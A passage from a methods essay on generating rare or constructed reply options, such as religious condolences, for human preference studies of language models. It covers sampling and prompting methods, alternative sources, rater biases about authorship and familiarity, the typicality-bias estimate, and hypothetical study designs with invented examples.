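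Requiring a structured format may also reduce the variety of answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports this effect for prompts such as "Name a fruit". Some versions of verbalized sampling require a structured format, so plain text is worth trying first.

A model can also give every option the same opening. *Lost in the Request* (2026) describes this problem in a study that needed many sentence rewrites. The team asked for six candidates at a time, each with a different framing, removed those that failed automatic checks, and favoured the one whose opening words had appeared least often so far. The same procedure would make it harder for raters to spot constructed condolences by their first few words.

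*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts or sampling settings weren't enough to bring back variety in book reviews and code. A researcher with access to a model's weights can also restore some of its layers to their state before instruction training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that this increased variety, even when combined with verbalized sampling. But it creates a different policy, so the study should treat the results as answers from another model.

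### Choosing ideas by dice

Gacha Decoding, which Geng and colleagues named after machines that dispense random toys, leaves the random choices to a computer's random number generator instead of the language model. For a condolence, it would work like this:

1. The model names the decisions that shape the reply, such as the source of comfort, the tone and the practical advice.
2. For the source of comfort, the model lists options such as friends, time, nature and faith. The generator picks one, with equal chances.
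3. The model lists options for the tone that fit the first choice, and the generator picks again. This continues through the remaining decisions.
4. The model proposes several full plans based on these choices, the generator picks one, and the model writes the reply.

Each choice affects the next list, so the method can reach combinations that the model might not produce when listing whole replies. When asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote some stories in the second person with this method and none with any other method.

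With 256 answers per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, Gacha Decoding produced 7.1 times as much variety as ordinary sampling in open-ended chat, counting only answers that passed the quality check. It needed about 55 answers to match the variety of 256 answers from lists, and about 12 to match 256 from verbalized sampling. When the team let the model choose from its own options, variety fell from 10.61 to 5.34 because the model kept choosing from the middle of the list. The evaluation used automatic scores, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the extra variety or find the answers as good.

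The plan may be the most useful part for a preference study. A researcher could have the model write two replies from the same plan, changing only the source of comfort from friends to faith. The replies would match in tone, advice and intended length, but the researcher would still have to check for other differences that the model introduced while writing.

### Stated probabilities are not measurements

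When a model labels a reply "probability 0.01", the number is not a measurement of how often it gives that reply, and the two can differ widely. In the illustration in *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one every time. Asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gave five others, with probabilities totaling 62%. If it really told those five jokes 62% of the time, five separate requests would miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

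The method is also meant to recover the probabilities the model learned before instruction and preference training. Even if the stated numbers were accurate for that earlier model, they wouldn't show how often the policy that raters normally see gives each answer. The researchers expect some error in the numbers, and compare them with an estimate of what the model learned before that training. Their other evidence that the method recovers earlier variety comes from the answers themselves. For questions such as "Name a US state", they compared how often each answer appeared with its frequency in a large collection of web text. In a test on poems, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model kept about 67% of its base model's variety after preference training when prompted with verbalized sampling, against 24% when asked for one poem at a time.

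A model's stated probabilities can be informative about people. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to the real distribution of human responses when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled simulated responses one at a time. This is a further sign that stated and sampled frequencies differ, so a probability limit in a prompt is best treated as a request for something unusual. To show that the policy rarely gives the resulting reply, researchers still have to sample from it with the plain prompt and count how often that reply appears.

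### Which method to use

Prompting is usually the better choice for studying rare content. The researcher can ask the model for a list of ideas, pick some at random, and have it write each one in full at ordinary settings. If the prompt keeps producing familiar ideas, forcing the opening words of an answer is a good alternative where the interface allows it.

Studies of wording can combine a raised temperature with a likelihood band to get phrasing that the model would normally avoid. These settings don't keep the content fixed, so readers then have to remove replies with errors or changed advice. When a study needs exactly the same advice in common and rare wording, editing by hand gives more control than decoding or prompting.

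## Taking options from other models, people and templates

Decoding and prompting draw on what the policy can write, so they can't supply an idea or a voice that it lacks. Another model, a person or a template may supply one, but changing the source changes much more than the attribute under study. A religious condolence from a person may also be shorter, more informal and less practical than the policy's secular one, and raters may reject it for any of those reasons.

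### Other post-trained models

The easiest substitute is another post-trained model, one with instruction or preference training. It writes fluently and answers the request, but its answer may be much the same as the policy's. The 21 models in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' study showed a narrow range of values, so a second model's default condolence will probably be secular too. The researcher has to run the log-likelihood and frequency checks on the policy under study, whoever wrote the option. A second model is most useful when the policy refuses a request for religious comfort or keeps diluting the religious content.

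A second model's answers also have their own patterns. *WorldPM* (2025) describes a test set of coding answers from four models. Claude 3 Haiku's correct answers tended to be its shorter ones, with a correlation of −0.6 between correctness and length, which was very different from the other models' pattern. A preference study would have a similar problem if the second model wrote short religious replies and long secular ones.

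To reduce this problem, the researcher can have the supplier write both a religious and a secular reply to each prompt, and test both against the same opponent. Habits that appear equally in both replies then cancel out, but someone still has to compare the replies' length, format and advice to find habits that appear only in the religious ones.

### Base models

Base models give much more varied answers than their post-trained versions. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended user requests. The Llama-3-8B base model gave 8.13 different answers on average, and its post-trained version gave 2.58. For Qwen3-14B, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports 9.26 for the base model and 3.58 for the post-trained version on 200 questions. That count groups answers by shared word pairs,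 so some of the variety may be only in wording.

Many answers from base models are unusable. A reward model gave the Llama base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the post-trained version's 7.62. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) found that Llama-3 base models often looped on generic definitions or echoed the prompt, while Qwen3 base models wrote orderly, informative answers.

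Putting a few example questions and answers before the prompt makes a base model more likely to reply. The examples should be about other topics, because the model may copy the content of an example condolence. The researcher should report how many samples they discarded and why. Comparing the best 10 of 200 religious replies with unselected secular replies would favour the religious ones.

Wang and colleagues combine a base model with a post-trained one. In one version of their method, the post-trained model writes function words such as "and" and "if". For other words, the base model takes over whenever it gives no single next word a high probability. The best of the several switching rules they tried improved a joint measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest existing methods that need no retraining. The method could give a study unusual content in fluent sentences, but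 it requires the weights of both models.

### People

People can supply views and experiences that models leave out. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators distinguished human from machine text with 87.6% accuracy across 16 data sets in nine languages. The main differences were in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. A person might name the hymn sung at a funeral or describe a custom of their own faith. But raters who choose that reply may like its concreteness rather than its religious content, and a secular reply that named a favourite song might do just as well.

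Human writing also contains misspellings, slang and factual errors. Its length varies widely, and its quality depends on who wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues that used pairs of descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. People chose GPT-4's description only 36% of the time and GPT-3.5's 29% of the time. Five language models given the same choice picked GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, so a model is a poor substitute for human raters when options come from different sources. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

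A study should use several writers and give them all the same prompt, length range and instruction to answer the question. Each writer can write both a religious and a secular reply, as a second model would. Some will write one of the two less convincingly, so the researcher should record which reply matches the writer's own beliefs. A writer who secretly uses a chatbot may submit an ordinary model answer, which is another reason to check the final text against the policy.

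### Templates

A template is a fixed text with gaps, such as "Many people find that ___ helps them at night. Try ___ for ten minutes before bed." Filling the gaps with "prayer" and "praying" gives a religious reply, and using "reading" twice gives a secular one. The two replies match in length, structure and tone without rewriting. A computer can also produce every combination of several attributes, as in a conjoint experiment.

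Templates sound formulaic, and raters who see the same sentences twice will quickly work out what varies. A template can't respond to details in the prompt unless it has gaps for them. A word can fit a gap grammatically but still sound odd, so someone has to read every combination.

Using one template for a whole study also limits how precisely the study can estimate an average effect across templates. If the effect of religious framing varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log odds, one template gives the average effect only to within about 0.8, however many raters take part. Sixteen templates would narrow that to about 0.2, if the study has enough raters to make the variation between them negligible.

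### When raters guess who wrote it

Raters may react to a style they associate with a source, or to their guess about the author. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts by people with paraphrases by language models. Most guessed which was which, though without much certainty. Their cues included repetitive vocabulary, uniform sentence length, punctuation and bullet lists.

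Beliefs about authorship can change people's choices. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), the share of people choosing the AI-written text fell to 47.8% when correct labels showed who had written each literary passage, significantly below the share without labels. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery with ten poems, five of them by ChatGPT. Participants told that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than participants told that an AI program had.

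Another 230 participants in that experiment rated each poem without a label and then guessed who wrote it. They rated poems 0.89 points higher when they thought a human wrote them, although they rated the AI poems higher on average (5.30 against 4.18). The guesses may have caused the ratings, but people may equally assume that a poem they like must have a human author. The similar size of the two gaps doesn't show which explanation is right. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found the same link for Czech poems and couldn't determine its direction either.

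Some evidence suggests that liking a text affects readers' guesses about who wrote it. One participant in *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research abstracts, identified human writing partly because it was "easy to follow". In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the AI text more readable in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume the more readable text was human.

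It is therefore risky to have raters guess who wrote a reply and then analyse only those who made a particular guess. Suppose 60 of 100 raters like a religious reply. Of those 60, 45 guess that a person wrote it, as do 10 of the 40 who dislike it. Among raters who guessed "person", 82% like the reply, and among the rest, 33% do. Neither figure is close to the 60% the researcher wants to measure. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that finding out whether liking affects belief or belief affects liking requires a design that manipulates one of them, for example by randomly assigning what raters learn about the author.

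### Forum answers against generated ones

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, asked separately which answer looked human and which one people would endorse. They collected answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora and from Reddit, and had language models answer the same questions. They requested some of the generated answers directly, specifying a level of popularity. Others came from a request that included a real answer as an example, or from a revision that cut over-explained reasoning.

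The team recruited 100 annotators at a university, all regular users of such sites. Each judged all 400 pairs of one real and one generated answer, shown in random order without votes or author names. They said which answer looked more like a real user's work and which they would prefer to like or endorse. The table counts majority verdicts, and its last two columns follow from the published percentages.

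| Generated answer | Looked more human than the real one | Preferred to the real one | Preferred, when it looked more human | Preferred, when the real one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 6.7% | 60.4% | 7 of 9 | 74 of 125 |
| With a real example | 25.4% | 63.4% | 29 of 34 | 56 of 100 |
| Revised to explain less | 31.1% | 67.4% | 36 of 41 | 53 of 91 |

The annotators usually thought the real answer looked more human, but they endorsed the generated one more often. Generated answers won 86% of the pairs in which they looked more human, and 58% even when they didn't. Annotators may have preferred answers because they looked human, or thought they looked human because they preferred them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that asking both questions on the same page may have influenced the responses. They also treat the advantage of the revised answers as only suggestive, because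 its confidence interval (59% to 75%) overlaps with the one for answers written from an example.

These results compare whole answers, so they don't show which property of an answer people preferred. They also don't show that people prefer model writing in general, since Laurito and colleagues' participants mostly chose the product descriptions written by humans. Forum answers are often hasty, and the team's collection deliberately included unpopular ones.

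### Making the sources comparable

One remedy is to have a single model rewrite every option in the same style. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) tested this on language models that judge answers and tend to favour their own. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers, measured against a panel of other models, fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2. Some bias remained, perhaps because the content of the answers also differed. People may respond differently, but the experiment suggests that rewriting removes only some of the traits that distinguish one source from another.

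Rewriting can also change the content. Chen, Wang and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the answers before and after rewriting and found that they largely overlapped, but such a plot wouldn't reveal that one condolence had lost its reference to God. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues had language models check 200 of their revised answers individually. Averaged across three outside judges, 92% kept the original stance, 7% contained unsupported additions and 4.5% had changed substantially in meaning. Even a rewriter told to preserve content will therefore spoil a few options in every 50, and people need to find them. Double rewriting helps cancel the rewriter's side effects, but it can't restore a detail that the first pass deleted.

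Matching length and format removes other clues. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues closed 34% of the measured gap between generated and real answers in reasoning, emotion and expression by limiting DeepSeek's answers to about two-thirds of their usual length. It is better to give all sources the same length range from the start, because cutting a human reply may remove its story and padding a short one adds advice that the writer never gave. Turning lists into paragraphs can make practical advice harder to use, and correcting slang can make a warm reply sound distant.

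To hide where an option came from, the researcher has to remove names, vote counts, sign-offs and phrases such as "as an AI". Raters will still imagine an author, and who they imagine can change what a sentence means. For example, "When my dad died" is sympathetic if a person wrote it but false if a chatbot did. If the study is about what a chatbot should say, the researcher can tell all raters to judge each text as a possible chatbot reply, and remove personal histories from every option.

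A separate group can test whether the matching worked by trying to sort the options by source. With four sources in equal numbers, guessing gives 25% accuracy. If the group does much better, its members should say which clues they used.

### One prompt with four sources

Suppose a user writes, "My mother died last month and I can't sleep. What can I do?" The policy's ordinary reply has 29 words: "I'm so sorry about your mother. Grief often disturbs sleep. Try keeping a regular bedtime, and talk to a friend before bed so you aren't alone with your thoughts." The researcher obtains four religious replies, all of which I invented for illustration.

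| Source | Religious reply | What differs besides religion |
|---|---|---|
| Another post-trained model | "I'm so sorry for the loss of your mother. Here are a few things that may help: pray before bed; read a comforting psalm; keep a regular bedtime; see a doctor if you still can't sleep next week." | 38 words, list format, medical advice, nothing about being alone |
| Base model | "Same here. My mother died in March and I pray to her every night. Does anyone else do this?" | 19 words, no sympathy or direct advice, speaks as another mourner, ends with a question |
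| Person | "so sorry hun. when my dad passed I said the rosary every nite til I dropped off. God's got her now" | 21 words, slang and misspellings, personal story, no direct advice |
| Template | "I am sorry for the loss of your mother. Many people find that prayer helps them at night. Try praying for ten minutes before bed." | 25 words, stiff wording, claim about what helps other people, no regular bedtime |

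If raters preferred the policy's reply to the person's, they might have objected to the rosary, the spelling or the lack of advice. The base model's reply doesn't answer the question, so the researcher would discard it and sample again.

For the others, the researcher might require three sentences of standard English, 25 to 30 words, an expression of sympathy and the advice about bedtime. The person's reply could become: "I'm so sorry about your mother. Try keeping a regular bedtime. Saying the rosary every night until you fall asleep may help, and she is with God now." This version keeps the rosary but drops the writer's father and the affectionate "hun", and it turns one person's experience into a recommendation. Raters who would have trusted a fellow mourner may find the same suggestion presumptuous.

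Each religious reply also needs a secular counterpart in the same style. The counterpart to the person's reply could suggest the radio instead of the rosary, and say that her memory is with the user rather than that she is with God. The researcher can then estimate the effect of religion separately for each source. If the effect is about 0.5 in log odds for the second model, the person and the template, one source's quirks are unlikely to explain it. If it is 0.5 for the person and zero for the others, the researcher should look for something that only the person's religious replies contain, such as a named practice like the rosary.

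## Whether raters mark down unfamiliar text

Raters may reject a religious condolence in favor of a secular one with the same length, style and advice because they aren't used to chatbots that mention God. Others may reject it because they dislike the religious content, and the data would show the same choice in both cases. If raters mark down anything unfamiliar, almost every constructed option will be rated lower for a reason unrelated to the attribute under study.

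Psychology gives some reason to expect that raters mark down unfamiliar text, and *Verbalized Sampling* estimates the size of this effect from existing preference data. But the estimate may include differences in quality. It also comes from answers that models ordinarily write, so it may not apply to answers they would almost never give.

### Why people might like the familiar, or the unusual

*Verbalized Sampling* cites several older findings. Zajonc reported in 1968 that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Alter and Oppenheimer reviewed research in 2009 on processing fluency, or how easily people take something in. Text that is easy to process tends to seem truer and better. Work on schema congruity suggests people accept information less critically when it fits their expectations.

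These explanations predict different reactions to a constructed option. If exposure matters most, raters should mind a religious condolence less after reading several. If fluency matters most, they should dislike "Of time, the mending in you will be having a need" but not "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", because only the first is hard to read. If expectations matter most, raters could also dislike the second, because they may not expect a chatbot to say it.

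Unfamiliar things can also please people. *Verbalized Sampling* cites a 1989 study of schema congruity by Meyers-Levy and Tybout, which found that people preferred new products that departed moderately from their category to ones that fit it perfectly or clashed with it badly. Raters might likewise find a fluent religious condolence a welcome surprise.

Research on reading gives some support for using log-likelihood as a measure of familiarity. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, linked the predictability of words to reading times across five language families. But *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) cites evidence that large models predict reading times less well than smaller ones, although they predict text better. The text to which a very large model assigns low probability may therefore differ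 from the text people find hard to read, and people can enjoy text that takes effort.

### The estimate from HelpSteer

*Verbalized Sampling* calls the preference for typical text "typicality bias" and models the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness for the task, and π_ref is a base model's probability for the answer. The noise ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets a higher reward.

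To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer was rated more helpful, using only the difference in average log-likelihood per token. They also fitted a model to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The last column below is calculated from α.

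| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Chance of winning when 1 nat per token less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 36% |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All | 0.46 (0.05) | 39% |
| GLM 4.5 | All | 0.49 (0.05) | 38% |

α is measured in log odds per nat per token, assuming natural logarithms. A difference of one nat per token is large for these data. The team reports that a difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats per token among the matched pairs. With a gap of that size, the more typical answer wins about 59% of the time. The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique* greatly overstates the effect by saying that raters "almost always" picked the most likely answers.

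### Tests on other data

The team also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other data sets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one. They repeated this with five base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

| Data set | Who chose | Preferred answer more likely |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer-v2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
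| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | People and models | 58.8–61.7% |

All 20 figures are above 50%, but the effect is weakest for the summaries, which people judged. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the lowest figure is compatible with no effect. The UltraFeedback result describes GPT-4's choices, not people's. Two other papers also studied models, so they are not evidence about human raters either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested whether language models prefer predictable stories, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models.

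These four tests don't control for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been better. The version of *Verbalized Sampling* submitted to the ICLR conference presented the same percentages as a measure of how well base models already agree with human preferences, which is just as plausible. People may favour typical text, or base models may assign higher probability to text that is good for other reasons.

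The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted *Verbalized Sampling* in 2026. Two papers from September 2026, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite its finding about raters, but neither tests it again with people. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the prompting method, which doesn't depend on the size of α.

### How a slight preference could narrow a model

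*Verbalized Sampling* uses α to explain why trained models repeat themselves. In the usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β). The typicality term in the reward contributes e^(α log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref^(α/β). Multiplying this by π_ref gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1. Among equally useful answers, training then makes those that were already likely more likely and the rest less likely. The team limits this argument to meaningful answers of roughly equal usefulness, such as the many possible jokes on one topic.

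The size of the effect depends on whether α is measured per nat of total or average log-likelihood. The formula uses an answer's total log-likelihood, but the team estimated α from the average per token. For a joke of 30 tokens, an α of 0.57 per nat of average log-likelihood equals 0.57/30, or 0.019, per nat of total log-likelihood. Suppose a base model tells just three jokes, all equally funny and 30 tokens long, and β is 0.1.

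| Joke | Base model | If 0.57 applied to the total (γ = 6.7) | With 0.57 per token (γ = 1.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 97% | 53% |
| B | 30% | 3% | 29% |
| C | 20% | 0.2% | 18% |

The direction is the same in both cases, but at this β the estimated preference would barely reduce the variety of jokes. With β at 0.01, joke A would reach about 77%.

Models also lose variety before preference training. In the team's test on a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, the diversity score for poems fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the drop came before preference training. Karouzos and colleagues found that two versions of Olmo 3 lost variety at different stages. The version trained to reason lost 62% of its base model's variety when it learned from examples. The version trained to follow instructions lost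 38% at that stage, and its main drop came during preference training.

A model's output may also narrow for reasons unrelated to raters' tastes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training a model to maximise its average reward naturally narrows its output, even when several answers are valid. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on examples can leave a model more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. Narrow output is therefore weak evidence that raters dislike unfamiliar answers.

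### What else α could measure

Two answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in usefulness. One might answer the question in the first sentence, while the other gives the same facts after a digression. If less likely answers are also less clear, the estimate of α will include the effect of clarity. Suppose familiarity has no effect on raters, and each point of clarity adds 1 to the log odds of winning. If answers that are one nat per token less likely are also 0.57 points less clear on average, the fitted α will be 0.57.

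Paired answers that differ in correctness tend to differ more in likelihood, which suggests that likelihood is related to quality. The published figures imply that the difference in likelihood between paired answers has a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats per token across all 28,283 pairs, compared with 0.6 among pairs with equal correctness.

Length could also contribute, because the start of a text is usually the hardest part to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* gives the extreme example of a one-word story, "Silence", which had an average surprise of 6.2 nats per token when a language model scored it without the prompt. Including the prompt reduces this problem, but longer answers may still have lower average surprise because they give the model more context. If raters also prefer longer answers, α will partly measure length, which the published model doesn't control for.

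Matching on correctness could instead hide part of the effect. If familiar text seems more accurate, raters may already have given it higher correctness ratings. Comparing only pairs with equal ratings would then exclude some of the advantage that *Verbalized Sampling* tries to measure. The true effect of familiarity could therefore be larger or smaller than the estimate.

### When the unusual option does better

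Evidence from other kinds of judgement doesn't show a uniform dislike of unpredictable text. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) analysed reviews of 8,005 conference papers and measured the papers' perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Papers with higher perplexity received slightly better ratings on average and were more likely to receive extremely good ones. Award-winning papers also had higher perplexity than others. The correlation with average ratings was tiny, at 0.03 or a little more. Reviewers may also have been rewarding new ideas rather than unusual sentences, and raters comparing condolences have less reason to value originality.

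Tastes can also change as a style becomes common. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) tracked how reviewers for the ICLR conference responded to complex vocabulary other than technical terms. In 2018, papers with more of it tended to score higher (a coefficient of +0.142). By 2025, the coefficient had fallen to −0.015, while such vocabulary had become more common in submissions. An unchanging "frozen" rater gave complex vocabulary almost the same weight in 2025 as in 2018 (+0.082 and +0.080). The yearly figures are noisy, and the comparison can't show why reviewers changed. They may have tired of the style or come to associate it with chatbots. Either way, they did not value it more as they saw more of it, although mere exposure alone would predict that they would.

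How unusual an option looks also depends on what raters see beside it. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026), 50 people picked their favourite from sets of eight designs. Two designs at the centre of the range appeared both in sets where the other six were similar and in sets where the other six varied widely. People chose a central design 34% of the time from the similar sets and 56% from the varied ones, compared with 25% by chance. The extreme designs may have been worse, and people may respond differently to text. But a religious condolence could lose support because it is the odd one out among three secular replies, even if raters would accept it when shown beside only one other reply.

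### Applying the estimate to constructed options

Correcting for unfamiliarity requires a reliable estimate of α. Suppose a religious condolence wins 40% of comparisons with a secular one, and a base model finds it 0.5 nats per token less likely. With the estimated α of 0.57, unfamiliarity accounts for 0.285 of its disadvantage in log odds, and the corrected share is 47%. If the true α is zero, the share stays at 40%, and if it is twice the estimate, the share rises to 54%. Depending on α, the same choices could mean that raters dislike the religious content, hardly care about it, or like it.

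The HelpSteer data can't show which correction is right for answers that raters would almost never see. Models wrote the answers in that data, and most pairs with equal correctness differed by well under one nat per token. For an option that is three nats per token less likely than its rival, an α of 0.57 predicts a 15% chance of winning, but this assumes that each extra nat lowers the log-odds of winning by the same amount. Beyond some point, raters might stop noticing further strangeness, or they might lose patience with it. Earlier research found that the most probable text can also get poor ratings, so the relationship can't be linear across the whole range.

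The correction may also use the wrong probabilities. A constructed option is rare under the *policy*, but α measures the effect of likelihood under a *base model*. A base model trained on many ordinary condolences may assign a fairly high probability to "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", even if the trained policy never writes it. The correction would then be close to zero. Raters might still find the reply strange coming from a chatbot, and neither model's likelihood would measure that directly.

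### Bias to remove, or part of what people want?

The best case for treating the preference for familiar text as a bias starts from the fact that a rater makes one choice at a time, while a model trained on those choices gives millions of answers. Suppose two condolences are equally likely before training, and 59% of raters pick the more familiar one. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the Bradley–Terry model gives the familiar one about 97% of the time. No rater asked for such uniformity, but the 41% who preferred the other condolence would hardly ever receive it.

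Collecting more of the same data won't solve this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a reward model can learn raters' preferences perfectly and still preserve their liking for conventional answers. Raters may also be unaware of what influences them. In the design experiment, people gave similar reasons for their choices whether they picked central designs or others. If fluency makes text seem truer than it is, some raters would presumably not want it to affect their ratings if they knew about it.

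Those who think familiarity is part of what people want can reply that text is often familiar because it works. A grieving person, for example, may need a sentence that takes no effort to understand. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, readers tended to prefer a language model's rewrites of scientific texts to the originals, most strongly for clarity and excitement. If some of α comes from clarity, removing it would make answers worse by the raters' own standards.

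The equation doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody observes r_true. Calling one term "true utility" and the other "bias" assumes that familiarity has no value of its own. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's service for comparing language models, acknowledges that the influence of an answer's style is hard to separate from genuine preference. Preferences also differ between groups of readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) cites studies in which ordinary readers often preferred AI-written texts and others in which expert judges consistently favoured human ones. A developer who trained a model not to favour conventional writing might replace ordinary readers' preferences with those of experts.

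The argument about millions of answers is strong, but it isn't specific to familiarity, since training can also turn a 59% preference for warmth or brevity into nearly uniform answers. It is a reason not to always give everyone the majority's favourite, but it doesn't show that the majority's taste is mistaken. Someone can prefer the familiar joke in every comparison and still not want to hear it every day. Comparisons between single answers can't show this, but asking people to choose between *sets* of jokes would.

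How a study of constructed options should treat familiarity depends on what the study is meant to measure. A developer who wants to know how users would react to a religious condolence tomorrow should keep their surprise in the result, because it is part of that reaction. But in a study of whether people value religious comfort, a reaction that would disappear after a week of seeing such replies should not count against the condolence.

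## Designing and analysing a study that separates strangeness from content

An answer can be rare for a model and still familiar to a rater. Someone who has received a few condolence cards may have read "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength" several times, even if the model almost never writes it. Raters don't see the model's probabilities, so an answer's rarity can affect them only through how familiar the answer is. A researcher can therefore choose both familiar and unfamiliar rare answers and compare how raters judge them.

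### Choosing options by rarity and familiarity

The four replies below are invented examples for a policy that usually gives secular advice.

| | Familiar to most raters | Unfamiliar to most raters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy often gives it | "Your friends can help you through this." | "When the grief is too much, name five things you can see." |
| Policy almost never gives it | "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength." | "You could tell the bees that she has died, as beekeepers used to." |

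The frequency check on the policy determines an option's row. To determine its column, the researcher can ask people who take no other part in the study how often they have read something similar. The researcher should also ask how surprised they would be to get it from a chatbot, because a sentence that is familiar from greeting cards can still be surprising when a chatbot writes it.

If raters accept both replies in the left column and reject both in the right, the reason is probably unfamiliarity. If they reject only the replies in the bottom row, they may dislike hearing a chatbot say things chatbots don't usually say. Each cell needs several options, because the naming exercise and the bees differ in many ways besides how often the policy suggests them.

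Using familiar options also narrows the conclusion. The religious sentences that most people know tend to be mild, so a good result for card verses is little evidence of how people would judge a reply that calls the death God's will. Average familiarity can also hide the difference between churchgoers who know a phrase by heart and others who have never come across it.

### An invented study

In this hypothetical study, the policy's ordinary reply to a grieving user is "Give yourself time, and let your friends help you through this." A researcher changes the content by replacing "your friends" with "your faith", and changes the wording by moving the verbs according to a fixed rule. People make 400 comparisons between each constructed option and the ordinary reply.

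| Option | Text | Wins | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare content, ordinary wording | "Give yourself time, and let your faith help you through this." | 55% | 0.20 |
| Ordinary content, rare wording | "To yourself time give, and your friends through this you help let." | 35% | −0.62 |
| Rare content, rare wording | "To yourself time give, and your faith through this you help let." | 40% | −0.41 |

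If content and wording affect raters independently, their effects on the log odds should add up. Adding the log odds for the first two options gives 0.20 − 0.62 = −0.42, which predicts that the third option wins 1 / (1 + e^0.42), or 39.7%, of comparisons. It won 40%, so the data fit a small liking for the religious content and a strong dislike of the odd wording.

Raters preferred the answer offering religious comfort when it was in normal English, and even in odd wording, mentioning faith did better than mentioning friends (40% against 35%). A researcher who had tested only the third option, perhaps because a high temperature had produced it, could easily have concluded that raters reject religious comfort, because that option won only 40% of its comparisons (95% interval about 35% to 45%).

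The calculation assumes that an ordinary reply with no change in content or wording would win half the time. That may be false if the constructed options have been through a rewriter and their opponent hasn't. A fourth arm can check this by using an ordinary reply that the rewriter has only paraphrased. If the paraphrase won 45% of the time, the baseline log odds would be −0.20 instead of 0. Additivity would then predict 44.6% for the third option, and its 40% would suggest that raters particularly dislike faith when it is oddly worded.

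### Placebo edits

The faith reply's 55% reflects both raters' opinion of faith and their reaction to any unusual suggestion. A placebo edit makes the reply as improbable under the policy as the test edit does, but without mentioning religion. For example, the researcher could write "Give yourself time, and let birdsong help you through this."

If the birdsong reply wins 45% of the time, its log odds are −0.20. The faith reply then has an advantage of 0.40 over this equally rare secular suggestion, twice its advantage over the ordinary reply. In the arms with odd wording, the friends reply already serves as a similar control, because it has the same odd wording without the religion.

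A placebo edit has content of its own, which can affect how raters judge it. Raters might find birdsong trivial, while a reply that suggested gardening might win 52% of the time. Using gardening as the placebo instead of birdsong would then cut the advantage of faith from 0.40 to 0.12. A study should therefore use perhaps ten placebos and report how much their results vary. Matching placebos on log-likelihood doesn't make them equally strange to people, so the separate group that rates familiarity should rate the placebos too.

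### What else raters infer

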